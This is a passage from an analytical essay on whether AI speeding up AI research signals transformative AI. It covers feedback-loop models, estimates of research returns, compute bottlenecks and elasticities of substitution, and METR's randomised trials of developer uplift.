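Research speedup would be a necessary sign if transformative AI never came without it, and a sufficient one if transformative AI always followed.

On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu argue for a future in which, roughly, companies keep buying more chips, businesses gradually adopt the resulting AI, and AI research never gets much faster. They consider an intelligence explosion implausible but are convinced that explosive economic growth is coming. Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* derives such growth from standard economic models plus the assumption that AI can substitute for human workers. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that compute, investment, data and energy can all keep growing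 on trend until 2030. It mentions substantial automation of research only as something that might push AI off the trend.

If these writers are right, transformative AI could arrive without a large research speedup. It would still be strange if nothing unusual happened inside AI companies, because an AI able to replace most office workers could also do much of an AI laboratory's work. If research still failed to speed up, the most likely reason would be a shortage of compute. Researcher uplift would then be high and research speedup low, so a forecaster who watched only the speedup would miss the warning.

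In one hypothetical case, AI research runs ten times as fast, so a year's progress takes about five weeks, but the resulting systems are good at AI research and little else. Chan and colleagues accept that AI could surpass people in narrow fields such as mathematics long before it does so generally. *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit*, by Cotra and Narayanan, begins from Arvind Narayanan's idea that the outside world limits how fast AI can develop. Self-driving cars and travel-booking agents have to learn from failures in real conditions, and people may not want to be the test subjects.

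Generally capable systems could also run into physical limits. New technologies need experiments, specialised materials and supply chains, all of which take time. The economists Jones and Tonetti model an economy in which the slowest tasks limit total output. Growth accelerates, but output is only 4% higher in 2040 and 19% higher in 2060 than it would have been without the acceleration, because people still do some of the tasks and improve slowly at them. They calibrated the model on past automation, so its percentages may not apply after a tenfold research speedup, but the same kind of bottleneck could still occur.

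Cotra answers that automated research would produce systems able to learn new skills, including robot control and mining, from orders of magnitude less data than today's AI needs. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, she guesses that AI could be running the machinery that makes more AI within a year or two of outperforming the best human experts at all remote work. If she is right, neither obstacle would last long. A tenfold speedup alone is therefore not sufficient, but it would be much more alarming if AI were also learning new tasks from less and less data. Toner and colleagues recommend measuring this as AI research becomes more automated.

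The speedup might instead rise to 2 and stay there if some of the work had to remain with people. *AI's most important number has never been measured* calculates that, for knowledge work in general, the largest possible gain is fivefold if a fifth of the work must stay human. Published estimates of that fraction reflect how people spend their time now, so they may be far above the minimum the work requires. In AI research, compute limits the gain further. If about 28% of the work stayed human, researcher uplift could not exceed Kwa's figure of 3.52, which gives a research speedup of only 2.

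If research were the only thing delaying transformative AI, a lasting doubling of research speed would halve the wait. Someone who thinks researchers would have needed 10 years without AI's help should then expect it in 5, and someone who thinks they would have needed 60 should expect it in 30. These two people can agree about the speedup and still disagree by 25 years about the date, because the date also depends on how much research remains.

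No one can tell from a measured twofold research speedup whether it will stay at two or rise to ten. Toner and colleagues observe that when nobody has yet found a major bottleneck, either none exists or it has not yet begun to slow research. A twofold speedup would still indicate how capable AI already is. Based on Davidson's guesses, it would suggest that AI could do at least a fifth of the cognitive tasks in the world economy.

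### Decisive or only informative

Few people make the strong claim, that research speedup is the decisive indicator, without qualifying it. AI 2027 comes close in practice, since it uses its progress multiplier to work out how quickly one milestone follows another. The forum reply also comes close, though its claim is only "more likely than not" and is mainly about what will matter most.

Cotra wants evidence about productivity inside AI companies more than any other evidence, but she doesn't expect it to settle the disagreement over AI's economic effects. In the 80,000 Hours interview, the host describes forecasts that range from an extra 0.3 percentage points of economic growth a year to total growth of 1,000% a year or more. Cotra says that measuring how much AI speeds up AI research "will not address all of this" but is a step in the right direction. In her account, people who expect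 little change reason from the past 150 years, when growth stayed at roughly 2% even as electricity and computers spread, while people who expect a great deal of change reason from 10,000 years of accelerating growth. A high speedup in a few companies would surprise the first group, but it wouldn't prove them wrong about the wider economy.

The weak claim, that research speedup is one informative sign among several, has much wider support. Chan and colleagues want governments to collect data on the automation of AI research and the pace of AI progress in order to detect an intelligence explosion as it begins. They judge that productivity gains are not yet large enough to start one. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* and Greenblatt's thought experiment also treat AI's usefulness in AI research as evidence that other milestones are closer. That evidence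 would count even if the feedback loop turned out to be weak.

Erdil and Barnett can also accept the weak claim, since they dispute only how research ranks against ordinary work. Epoch AI, which published their article, has since begun to track the automation of AI research. Its _Toward an O*NET for AI R&D_ divides the work of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks and rates how far current AI automates each one, from 0 to 5, so that forecasters can follow the ratings over time.

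## When the feedback loop sustains itself

AI can speed up research without making progress accelerate year after year. Suppose better methods triple a company's compute multiplier every year. If AI then doubles the pace of research, the multiplier grows ninefold a year. On a logarithmic graph, the line gets steeper once and then stays straight. It keeps bending upwards only if the faster research keeps producing better AI that increases the speedup, from 2 to 3 to 4.

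Meanwhile, research gets harder as the easy discoveries run out. If AI's help grows faster than the difficulty, the loop sustains itself and progress accelerates even without more staff or chips. If the difficulty grows faster, progress slows unless something else drives it.

### Deriving the condition

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones published an equation for how research effort turns into new technology. Tom Davidson and colleagues at the research organisation Forethought apply it to AI. Let A be the quality of a company's AI software, measured by how much the software can do with a given amount of compute, and let E be research effort. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to".

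rate of improvement ∝ E^λ × A^(1−β)

The exponent λ (lambda) allows for losses from parallel work. If λ is 0.7, twice as much effort produces only 1.6 times as much progress, because researchers duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate. The number β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, constant effort improves the software by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, that percentage halves each time A doubles.

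Effort combines cognitive labour, L, with compute, C, in the same way as Greenblatt's formula:

E = L^α × C^(1−α)

With compute fixed, doubling the labour multiplies effort by 2^α. Now suppose that AI does all the research. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so L is proportional to A. Putting A in place of L gives:

rate of improvement ∝ A^(λα) × A^(1−β) = A^(1+λα−β)

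Dividing both sides by A turns this into a percentage growth rate:

growth rate of A ∝ A^(λα−β)

If λα is larger than β, the exponent is positive and growth speeds up as the software improves. The returns parameter, r = λα/β, expresses the same comparison as a ratio. The loop accelerates when r is above 1, fades when r is below 1 and runs at a steady rate when r is 1.

When β = 1, each doubling of A takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. The table assumes that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, which Chan and colleagues give as the recent doubling time for training efficiency.

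| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Tenth doubling | First ten doublings together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.23 | 29 months | 136 months |
| 1 | 1 | 4.5 months | 45 months |
| 1.2 | 0.87 | 1.3 months | 26 months |
| 1.9 | 0.54 | half a day | 10 months |

Even the fading loop makes the software about a thousand times better, though it takes more than 11 years. At the other extreme, nobody could train and test a new generation of AI in half a day. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) calls the time one cycle of the loop takes the "generation time", and shows that growth can't reach infinity by a fixed date unless this time falls towards zero. A frontier training run can take three months or more. Companies can shorten the cycle by improving an existing model instead of training a new one, but Ord expects faster-than-exponential growth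 to end once they can't shorten it further.

### Estimates of r

No company has fully automated its research, so estimates of r come from the history of human research. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), Daniel Eth and Davidson found in a 2025 Forethought report that past software progress would not have accelerated without additional feedback loops. In Jones's terms, β is not negative, so acceleration has to come from AI's labour.

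Chan and colleagues, who include Eth and Davidson, use the same model but ignore limits on compute, in effect setting α to 1. They take their numbers from a 2025 article by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who compared progress in three areas of AI research with the number of people publishing in each. The article's central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9, with wide 90% intervals of 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2. Only the last interval rules out a fading loop.

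Averaged over the three areas, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. Chan and colleagues calculate from these averages that progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation. But a λ of 1.40, which means that doubling the number of researchers multiplied progress by 2.6, is odd because in Jones's theory λ is at most 1, since extra researchers get in each other's way. A likely explanation is that compute grew along with the number of researchers, so the estimate includes gains that came from compute. Chan and colleagues warn that this would make r too high.

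Restoring α, with Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 for labour, lowers the central estimates from 1.2–1.9 to 0.66–1.05, and the loop would probably fade. Whether compute limits research that much is a separate dispute.

Other errors could make estimates of r too low. Most estimates leave out improvements from reinforcement learning and from better tools for the model to use. The derivation also considers only the number of AI researchers, although one brilliant researcher may achieve things that no number of mediocre ones could. Finally, it is unclear whether anyone has measured the right quantity, because the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how much compute its models need to run, while the historical data measure how much compute it takes to train them.

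### While people still do part of the work

With a starting speedup of 2 and an r of 1.6, Forethought's online calculator projects a nearly thousandfold increase in AI research labour within a year. That is alarming because a speedup of 2 may not be far off. But the derivation above assumed full automation, and the loop is weaker while people still do part of the work.

In that case, doubling A multiplies research labour by 2^s, where s is below 1. The exponent λα becomes sλα, so the loop accelerates only if s × r is above 1. At r = 1.2, s has to be above 0.83.

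For the researcher who spends half her time on code, s depends on how easily extra code can replace her other work. If it can do so as easily as the Cobb-Douglas function implies, and doubling A doubles the code she gets from AI, then s is 0.5 and s × r is only 0.6. If her research requires code and other work in a fixed mix, s starts at 0.5 and shrinks towards zero as coding gets faster. Automating more of her tasks would raise s again. A loop that is too weak to sustain itself today can therefore become strong enough in two years, even if r doesn't change.

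Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the loop as it is now. They call it self-sustaining if AI progress would accelerate without any growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs. Their condition multiplies three elasticities, each of which is the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another:

(return to research effort) × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of AI capability to software efficiency) > 1

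Under full automation this product equals r. They set the first elasticity to 1 because algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, as have the numbers of researchers and chips. They base the third on Epoch AI's capabilities index (ECI), where doubling a model's effective compute adds about 4.5 points. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must roughly double the company's research effort, an increase of about 15% per point.

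Cunningham and colleagues compare two models to see whether AI has been helping that much. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. If AI gave no uplift then and gives the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported in April 2026, each point raised the uplift by about 9%. They conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough", though the loops appear to be strengthening. Chan and colleagues also judge that the gains are still too small to start an intelligence explosion, but they rely on this calculation, so their judgment doesn't independently support the conclusion.

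The estimate of how research effort responds to AI capability is the weakest part, and Cunningham and colleagues say they have "almost no evidence" for it. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. That figure also describes people's productivity, and labour is only one input to research. The estimate also loosely pairs the uplift from the Claude Mythos Preview results with the 16 points from Opus 4.8. With Greenblatt's guess of 1.55 instead of 4, each point would add less than 3%.

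Other changes to the inputs would have the opposite effect. The 9% is an average over the whole period, and recent models may well have added more per point than earlier ones. The twelvefold uplift from Anthropic's later informal polls would just pass the threshold if spread over 16 points, but the company's best internal model presumably scores higher than Opus 4.8, which would spread the uplift over more points.

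The return to research effort is also uncertain enough to reverse the conclusion. Cunningham and colleagues list a newer estimate by Ho that all software progress multiplies efficiency by 10 a year instead of 3. If the other inputs stay the same, the threshold falls from 15% to about 7% per point, and a fourfold uplift would be enough to sustain the loop. But research inputs may also have grown faster lately, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

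Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, is more sceptical. In a guest post on the blog Noahpinion, he estimates that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues' formula gives a similar range with Greenblatt's lower uplift of 1.55. The loop is then about 5.6 times too weak, or about 10 times if labour also counts for only 0.55 of research effort. The estimated gap therefore depends mostly on how much of the reported uplift one believes.

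Naam also points out that OpenAI's models completed only 86% of research tasks without human help, even when the tasks would have taken a person less than 15 minutes. This is good evidence that AI can't run a laboratory alone, but weaker evidence that the feedback loop can't sustain itself, because AI could greatly speed up researchers who still have to check and correct its work. Naam expects autonomous self-improvement to arrive eventually, but doubts that it would become a runaway process without a major conceptual breakthrough. He adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

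### A reproduction number for AI research

Epidemiologists ask whether each infected person infects more than one other. Mikhail Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, asks a similar question about AI: does a small improvement in AI's research ability lead to a larger improvement in the next round of development? His "recursive reproduction number" is

R = χ × a / σ

Here a is how strongly better AI raises research productivity, χ (chi) is the fraction of that gain that reaches the next model after testing, integration and training, and σ (sigma) is how fast further progress gets harder. If AI does all the research and the whole gain reaches the next model, R equals r.

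More staff or chips speed up both research gains and the exhaustion of easy ideas, so they don't change whether R is above 1. Burtsev concludes that rapid progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of a self-amplifying loop. A rich company can improve its AI very quickly with a loop too weak to sustain itself, while another company's loop might already be strong enough even though its progress still looks ordinary.

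Delays also limit how fast the feedback loop can speed up research. In Burtsev's model, an extra gain can't grow faster than ln(R)/τ, where τ (tau) is the delay before an improvement contributes to the next round of research. If the delay is half a year and R is 1.5, the gain takes at least ten months to double, however much research the company does.

Burtsev's simulations show that a feedback loop can matter even when R is below 1. Without any feedback, the simulated AI reaches general human-level ability in 24 years and superintelligence in 96. A loop with R always below 1 shortens these times to about 21 and 74 years. In another scenario, R rises slightly above 1 and falls back well before the first milestone, yet the milestones arrive in about 13 and 25 years. A forecaster who waited for clear proof that R was above 1 would miss most of this speedup.

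These dates are illustrations. Burtsev chose the strength of the feedback, the surviving fraction and the growth in difficulty to produce different kinds of behaviour, and he says no direct estimates of them exist. His paper shows how a loop could behave but doesn't estimate today's R.

Measuring one company may not be enough. In the model, if laboratories learn from each other's discoveries, the industry as a whole can pass the threshold while every company remains below it. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, an open network of three such laboratories gets from human-level AI to superintelligence faster than closed laboratories do, with less research effort.

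A loop that passes the threshold may not stay above it. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves one part of the training process until the parts it can't improve limit further progress. Suppose two processes each account for half the compute in a training run, and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient. The run now needs 55% of the original compute. Another tenfold gain in that process reduces the total only to 50.5%. The spurt ends there unless AI also learns to improve the other process. Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest gains where checking results takes few resources, such as making models run faster, and smaller gains where it takes many, such as designing new model architectures.

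### If AI only keeps up with harder ideas

Even if AI does more of the research every year, progress may not accelerate. In fields from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required more and more research effort. AI looks similar in Cunningham and colleagues' figures, where staff and chips tripled each year while efficiency grew at a steady rate, also tripling each year.

If a company stopped adding staff and chips, AI would have to triple the research effort every year to maintain that pace. A tripling of efficiency adds about seven ECI points. At 9% per point, seven points would multiply research effort by only about 1.8, so progress would slow even though AI was doing more of the work each year. On these numbers, the sceptic is right about the present. But the gain per point has probably been rising, and the sceptic gives no reason to think it will stop rising before it reaches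 15%.

When companies keep adding staff and chips, as they do in practice, even a weak loop raises the pace of progress. Suppose the loop has half the strength it needs to sustain itself. Each gain in software then leads to a second gain half as large as the first, a third gain a quarter as large as the first, and so on. The pace settles at 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2 times its old value. The 1.9-fold acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic could therefore come from a loop with about half the necessary strength. It could also be an early stage of a loop in which the pace never settles.

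The table shows what an observer would see in each case, provided that nothing else changes.

| How AI's help develops | Pace while the company keeps adding staff and chips | Pace if it stops adding them |
|---|---|---|
| One boost, with no growth afterwards | Jumps, then drifts back to the old pace | Jumps, then keeps slowing |
| Grows with each model, but too weakly | Rises, then settles at a faster pace | Slows |
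| Grows enough to outpace harder ideas | Keeps rising | Keeps rising |

A loop too weak to sustain itself is hard to distinguish at first from a self-sustaining one, because both speed up progress. At an r of 1.2, a doubling that takes 4.5 months is followed by one that takes 3.9 months. The difference is about 18 days, and outsiders would have to detect it from uncertain estimates of how much compute companies used to train their recent models.

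The amount each new model adds to research is a more useful indicator. If one ECI point brought 9% more research effort last year and 12% this year, the loop is getting stronger, whether the speedup so far is 1.3 or 3. A company could estimate this by randomly assigning its newest model to some teams and the previous model to the rest. Cunningham and colleagues would like a trial that measures the benefit of extra capability this way. The uplift studies so far don't report results in a form that gives the gain per ECI point.

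## Whether compute limits the speedup

In Greenblatt's formula, enough extra labour can always make up for missing compute. Many sceptics doubt that it can.

In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson sets out the objection that compute will limit the speedup, then argues against it. On this view, researchers have to test a new training method to know whether it works, and tests need chips, which AI labour doesn't create. Automated engineers could make better use of the existing chips for a while, but once they had optimised every experiment, more engineers would add nothing. Good ideas also get harder to find, so each advance takes more experiments than the last, and progress slows down again.

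If this is right, a company could have a very large researcher uplift but a small research speedup. A forecaster who watched only staff productivity would then expect transformative AI much too early.

### How the elasticity sets a ceiling

The size of the problem depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, σ. Suppose AI multiplies a company's research labour by 10 while its research compute stays the same. With Greenblatt's 0.55 and 0.45 as the weights on labour and compute, the general formula is:

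research speedup = [0.55 × 10^((σ−1)/σ) + 0.45]^(σ/(σ−1))

The exponents differ from those in Kwa's formula because a researcher can move her time from one task to another, whereas the amount of compute here is fixed. As σ approaches 1, the result approaches 10^0.55, or 3.5. At an elasticity of 0.5, it is much lower:

research speedup = 1 / (0.55/10 + 0.45) = 1 / 0.505 = 2.0

Unlimited labour would shrink the first term to zero, leaving a speedup of 1/0.45, or about 2.2. The tenfold increase therefore already provides most of the gain possible from adding labour.

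| Elasticity (σ) | Speedup with 10 times the labour | Speedup with 1,000 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 2.7 | 5.6 | 6.4 |
| 0.83 | 3.1 | 14 | 54 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 45 | none |
| 2 | 4.8 | 318 | none |

Any elasticity below 1 puts a ceiling on the speedup. Davidson reports that economists' estimates for other parts of the economy run from about 0.45 to 0.87. If labour and compute have equal weights, these estimates imply a maximum pace of software progress somewhere between 2 and 100 times today's. With the manufacturing figure of 0.7 that Erdil and Barnett used, the maximum is about 6 times today's pace.

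*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) works out when a fully automated feedback loop can sustain itself, given the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labor. If the elasticity is above 1, the condition doesn't depend on compute, and the higher estimates of r (1.2–1.9) apply. If it is exactly 1, the lower estimates (0.66–1.05) apply. If it is below 1, the loop can sustain itself indefinitely only if ideas get easier to find as software improves, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

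For a forecaster, the size of the maximum speedup matters more than whether a maximum exists. An elasticity of 0.83 rules out an unlimited speedup, but it still allows research to run more than 50 times as fast as today.

### Two opposite estimates from AI companies

Whitfill and Wu also tried to measure the elasticity in AI research itself. They gathered 27 company-years of data on staff numbers, wages, chip prices and training compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became far cheaper relative to salaries over this period, so companies should have bought much more of it per employee if labour and compute can easily replace each other. The elasticity is the percentage by which compute per employee rises when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute.

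Their first estimate was 2.58. At that value, labour can readily replace compute, and there is no ceiling.

Whitfill and Wu's second estimate used the same data but assumed that research needs near-frontier experiments, meaning experiments close in size to the company's largest training runs. The resulting elasticity was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra compute.

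Counting compute in near-frontier experiments instead of chip-hours matters because training runs grew so much. Suppose the price of computing falls to a tenth of its earlier level while the largest training run grows a hundredfold. An hour on a chip is now ten times cheaper, but an experiment as large as the biggest run costs ten times as much. Companies were spending a growing share of their research budgets on compute. If they were buying chip-hours, they were switching to something that had become cheaper, as people do when two goods can replace each other. But if they were buying near-frontier experiments, the price had risen faster than wages, and they presumably spent more because they couldn't do without them.

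Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had only one figure for how much compute goes to research, from a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024. They applied this ratio to every company and year, so their data contain no variation in the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run. They acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong.

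The first estimate is also sensitive to how compute prices are calculated. It fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu used a different method. They describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1 and would imply a ceiling on the speedup, though a very high one.

The study's main contribution is to identify the question the two sides need to settle, which is whether small experiments are good enough. If they are, labour may be able to replace much of the compute, but it probably can't if the experiments have to be near-frontier in scale.

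### Bottlenecks in other fields

Economists have more evidence about research in general. Jones treats a research project as many tasks, some done by people and some by machines, and measures bottlenecks with a parameter θ. When θ is −1, the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, and the slowest tasks largely determine the pace of the project. He and Mohammad Ahmadpoor found a median θ of about −1 in an earlier study of hundreds of scientific and technological fields. That study compared teams made up of different people, so it is only indirect evidence about machines.

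Jones adds an example from economics, his own field. Inverting by hand one of the matrices in a modern statistical analysis would take him his entire lifetime, but his computer does it in a minute. Economics has not advanced at anything like that rate, because other tasks limit its progress.

In his model, the speedup depends more on how many tasks AI can do than on how well it does them. If machines account for a third of research spending and θ is −1, making them infinitely good at their present tasks speeds up progress by a factor of only 2.25. If AI handles half of the machine tasks and equipment such as telescopes and centrifuges does the rest, making the AI infinitely good gives a factor of 1.44. An infinitely capable AI that took over a quarter of human tasks would speed up progress by a factor of up to 4, and one that took over 90% by a factor of up to 225.

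Whether this applies to AI research depends on how much of the work is experimental. Jones lists software design among the fields where nearly all the work is cognition, so superintelligence could speed it up enormously. He puts drug development and particle physics at the other extreme. AI research belongs somewhere between these extremes, because researchers write software but have to test it on thousands of chips.

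Jones also holds the research budget fixed, whereas the sceptics hold compute fixed. If AI made research labour almost free, a company could spend its salary budget on chips. If compute had been 45% of its research spending, the company could now buy 2.2 times as much, which at an elasticity of 0.5 would raise the ceiling from 2.2 to 4.9. This assumes that the company could find that many chips for sale, and that AI labour would be almost free even though it runs on chips itself.

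### Where the chips go

A company can also give its experiments more compute by taking it from other uses, but cutting final training runs would free up little. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and that 9.6% of this went to the final runs that produced released models. The share was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies. The rest went to experiments, synthetic training data and unreleased models. Cancelling every final run would have given OpenAI's other research only about a tenth more compute.

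Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between research and serving users in 2025, after giving research the larger share in 2024. Moving the compute used to serve users to research would roughly double research compute and, by Greenblatt's formula, make research about 1.37 times as fast, but it would also eliminate most of the company's revenue.

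In 10 of the 25 interviews by Field and colleagues, AI researchers cited scarce compute as a reason to keep the best models internal. This is good evidence that chips are scarce, but weaker evidence that a shortage of experiments limits the pace of research.

Automated researchers need the same chips as their experiments. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* page lists an October 2026 finding that the value of OpenAI researchers' coding-agent use has recently doubled about every month. A use that takes up 1% of a company's research compute and doubles monthly would take up 64% after six months if the total stayed the same. Such growth must soon slow or displace experiments. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* expected the leading company to spend only 5–10% of its compute on running AI researchers, compared with 35% on their experiments and 20% on synthetic data.

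Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. If compute is the bottleneck, research can accelerate mainly because of this growth. But if research needs experiments nearly as large as the largest training runs, and those runs also quadruple in size, the company can run no more of these experiments than before.

Cunningham and colleagues say that one of the biggest unknowns is how companies divide research spending between staff, data, experiments and AI labour, and they ask companies to publish these figures. With several years of figures, economists could replace Whitfill and Wu's constant ratio with real data.

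### Getting more from the same chips

Davidson gives several reasons why elasticities from the rest of the economy may not apply to AI research. Economists usually estimate them from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two, whereas automation could multiply AI research labour by many thousands. Most estimates also cover short periods, and the elasticity is closer to 1 over longer ones, perhaps because businesses find new ways to make better use of whatever is plentiful. A factory might need decades to reorganise, but Davidson thinks fast automated researchers could do it in days or weeks.

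The usual estimates also measure the effect of adding workers rather than making them more capable. Davidson cites a survey that asked eight AI researchers what would happen if everyone at an AI company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. Their median guess was that progress would be six times as fast. If that is even roughly right, an elasticity of 0.5 is too low, because at that value even unlimited labour would speed up progress by only a factor of 2.2. However, eight people's guesses about a hypothetical company are weak evidence.

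More efficient algorithms also let the same chips run more experiments on models of a given ability. Davidson thinks this undermines the objection, which assumes a fixed supply of experiments. Whitfill and Wu mention an early example in which Google DeepMind's AI agent AlphaEvolve found improvements that cut the training time of language models by 1%. That saving is far too small to offset a serious shortage of compute.

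Choosing experiments better could save more compute. If one experiment in ten is useful and better judgment raises this to one in five, the same chips yield twice as many useful results. Chan and colleagues report that in some situations, AI systems already predict more accurately than human experts which research ideas will work. Automated researchers could also watch every run and stop the hopeless ones early. The washing-machine factory in Davidson's comparison has no similar options.

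Davidson considers how much faster software would improve if a company suddenly had trillions of superintelligent researchers but no new chips. He finds a speedup below 10-fold implausible and one below 30-fold somewhat implausible, which leads him to an elasticity between about 0.83 and 1. This is a judgment informed by conversations with AI researchers, and he admits that a sceptic could accept that the maximum speedup is low. He gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute will grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware.

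### Whether small experiments predict large ones

The sceptic's best answer is that more efficient algorithms don't let a company run more near-frontier experiments. A company that doubles its efficiency also uses the gain to build a better frontier model, and an experiment near that new frontier takes as large a share of its chips as before. Whether compute limits the speedup therefore depends largely on whether researchers can do without such experiments.

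The number of experiments a lab can afford depends on their size. In 2024, OpenAI had about $4.5 billion of its research compute budget left after the final training runs. That would have paid for only nine repeats of those runs at full size, or 9,000 at a thousandth of the size.

Researchers predict how large models will perform by training a series of small models of increasing size, fitting a curve to the results and extending it. The prediction fails if a method's advantage changes in a way that the small models don't reveal. For example, a method might halve the compute needed to train a tiny model but lose ten percentage points of that saving with every tenfold increase in size. It would then save nothing on a model 100,000 times larger. A researcher who tested several small sizes might notice the decline, but one who tested a single size would recommend the method for large models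 it doesn't help.

Chan and colleagues find the evidence mixed. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small scales, and further research could improve their methods. But small experiments may reveal little about what works at ever larger scales. If experiments have to grow in proportion to frontier training runs, the limited data suggest that software alone can't produce an intelligence explosion.

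Davidson points out that over the past ten years, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments that the world could run fell considerably. If these experiments were essential to algorithmic progress, he argues, that progress should have slowed down, but it didn't.

This is a good argument against the extreme view that progress depends entirely on near-frontier experiments. It doesn't show that labour can replace compute, because total research compute was growing very quickly throughout. Companies could run more small experiments, and larger ones, every year. Nobody has seen what happens to algorithmic progress when labour multiplies and compute stays the same.

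For the loop to sustain itself, researchers would also have to keep getting better at extrapolating from small experiments to large ones. Whitfill and Wu show that if experiments a thousandth of the size of the frontier were always enough, researchers could run a thousand times as many, but the condition for a self-sustaining loop would stay the same. It would change only if AI kept reducing the fraction needed. A company could check this by recording the smallest experiments, relative to its largest training run, that let researchers correctly predict which methods will work at that scale. If that fraction keeps shrinking, compute is becoming less of a limit.

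### Which measures include the limit

Most evidence about AI's help with research doesn't account for the compute limit. A trial that times engineers on coding tasks measures how quickly they finish, but not how long their code then waits for chips, which may be a week. Surveys of researcher uplift also leave out this wait if staff answer about their own work rather than the company's progress, as does the share of code that AI writes. All these measures could rise tenfold at a company whose models improve only twice as fast as before.

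The observed pace of progress already reflects compute limits, since a company can improve its models only as fast as its chips allow. The 1.9-fold acceleration that METR found at Anthropic therefore doesn't need to be discounted for scarce compute, although part of it may come from chips the company added.

Estimates converted from researcher uplift are only as reliable as the elasticity used in the conversion. Some theoretical models exclude compute limits by design. For example, the model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) covers only how AI labour replaces human labour, so it can't show whether a shortage of experiments would stop an intelligence explosion.

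Even a measure of speedup that includes the compute limit doesn't show how tight the limit is. Suppose AI caused all of Anthropic's acceleration and gave no help before it. By Greenblatt's division of progress between software and training compute, research there would be running about 2.35 times as fast as before. A researcher uplift of 4.7 would produce this at an elasticity of 1, and so would the twelvefold uplift from the staff polls at an elasticity of about 0.6. Today's pace is the same in both cases, but in the first, research could keep getting faster as AI labour grows, while in the second it could never exceed about 3.3 times the original pace without more compute.

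To tell these cases apart, a forecaster would need to track both researcher uplift and the pace of research. If uplift doubled from 5 to 10 with compute unchanged, research would become 46% faster at an elasticity of 1 but only 11% faster at 0.5. A weaker bottleneck would be much harder to detect. At an elasticity of 0.83, tenfold labour gives a speedup of 3.1, compared with 3.5 at an elasticity of 1, and that difference is well within the error of any existing measurement. The ceiling becomes obvious only after labour has grown far more.

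## Surveys and randomised trials of researchers

Measuring researcher uplift requires estimating how much a researcher would have achieved without AI. In a survey, researchers make this estimate themselves by comparing the month they actually had with an imagined month in which they had the same job and colleagues but no AI. In a randomised trial, experimenters collect a list of real tasks and randomly choose which ones people may use AI for. Random assignment should make the two groups of tasks about equally hard, so a large enough difference in working time can be attributed to AI. A trial doesn't depend on researchers imagining work without AI, but it measures only task speedup, and only for the tasks in the trial, whereas a survey can cover the whole job.

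### A slowdown that felt like a speedup

Between February and June 2025, METR paid 16 experienced developers $150 an hour to work on their own open-source projects. The developers described each task before starting it, and METR then randomly allowed or disallowed AI for that task. The developers recorded how long each task took. Tasks with AI allowed took 19% longer (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed AI had cut it by about 20%.

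The measured slowdown is out of date, since the tools of early 2025 were far weaker than today's, but the gap between the developers' estimates and METR's measurements is still important. The developers thought they needed only 80% of the usual time, a task speedup of 1.25, while the measured speedup was 1/1.19, or 0.84. They therefore overstated their speedup by a factor of about 1.5 and got its direction wrong. As of May 2026, METR knew of no other study that had collected both self-reports and experimental results from the same people on the same measure, so most of the evidence on the size of this error comes from these 16 developers.

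### Why the second trial broke down

METR started a second trial in August 2025. Its 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial, submitted more than 800 tasks. With AI allowed, the returning developers took 18% less time and the new ones 4% less, which are task speedups of 1.22 and 1.04. Both confidence intervals extend to a 9% slowdown.

METR doesn't trust these figures, mainly because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join a study that would bar them from using AI on half their tasks. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they were keeping some tasks out of the study. One developer said he avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20 hours without it.

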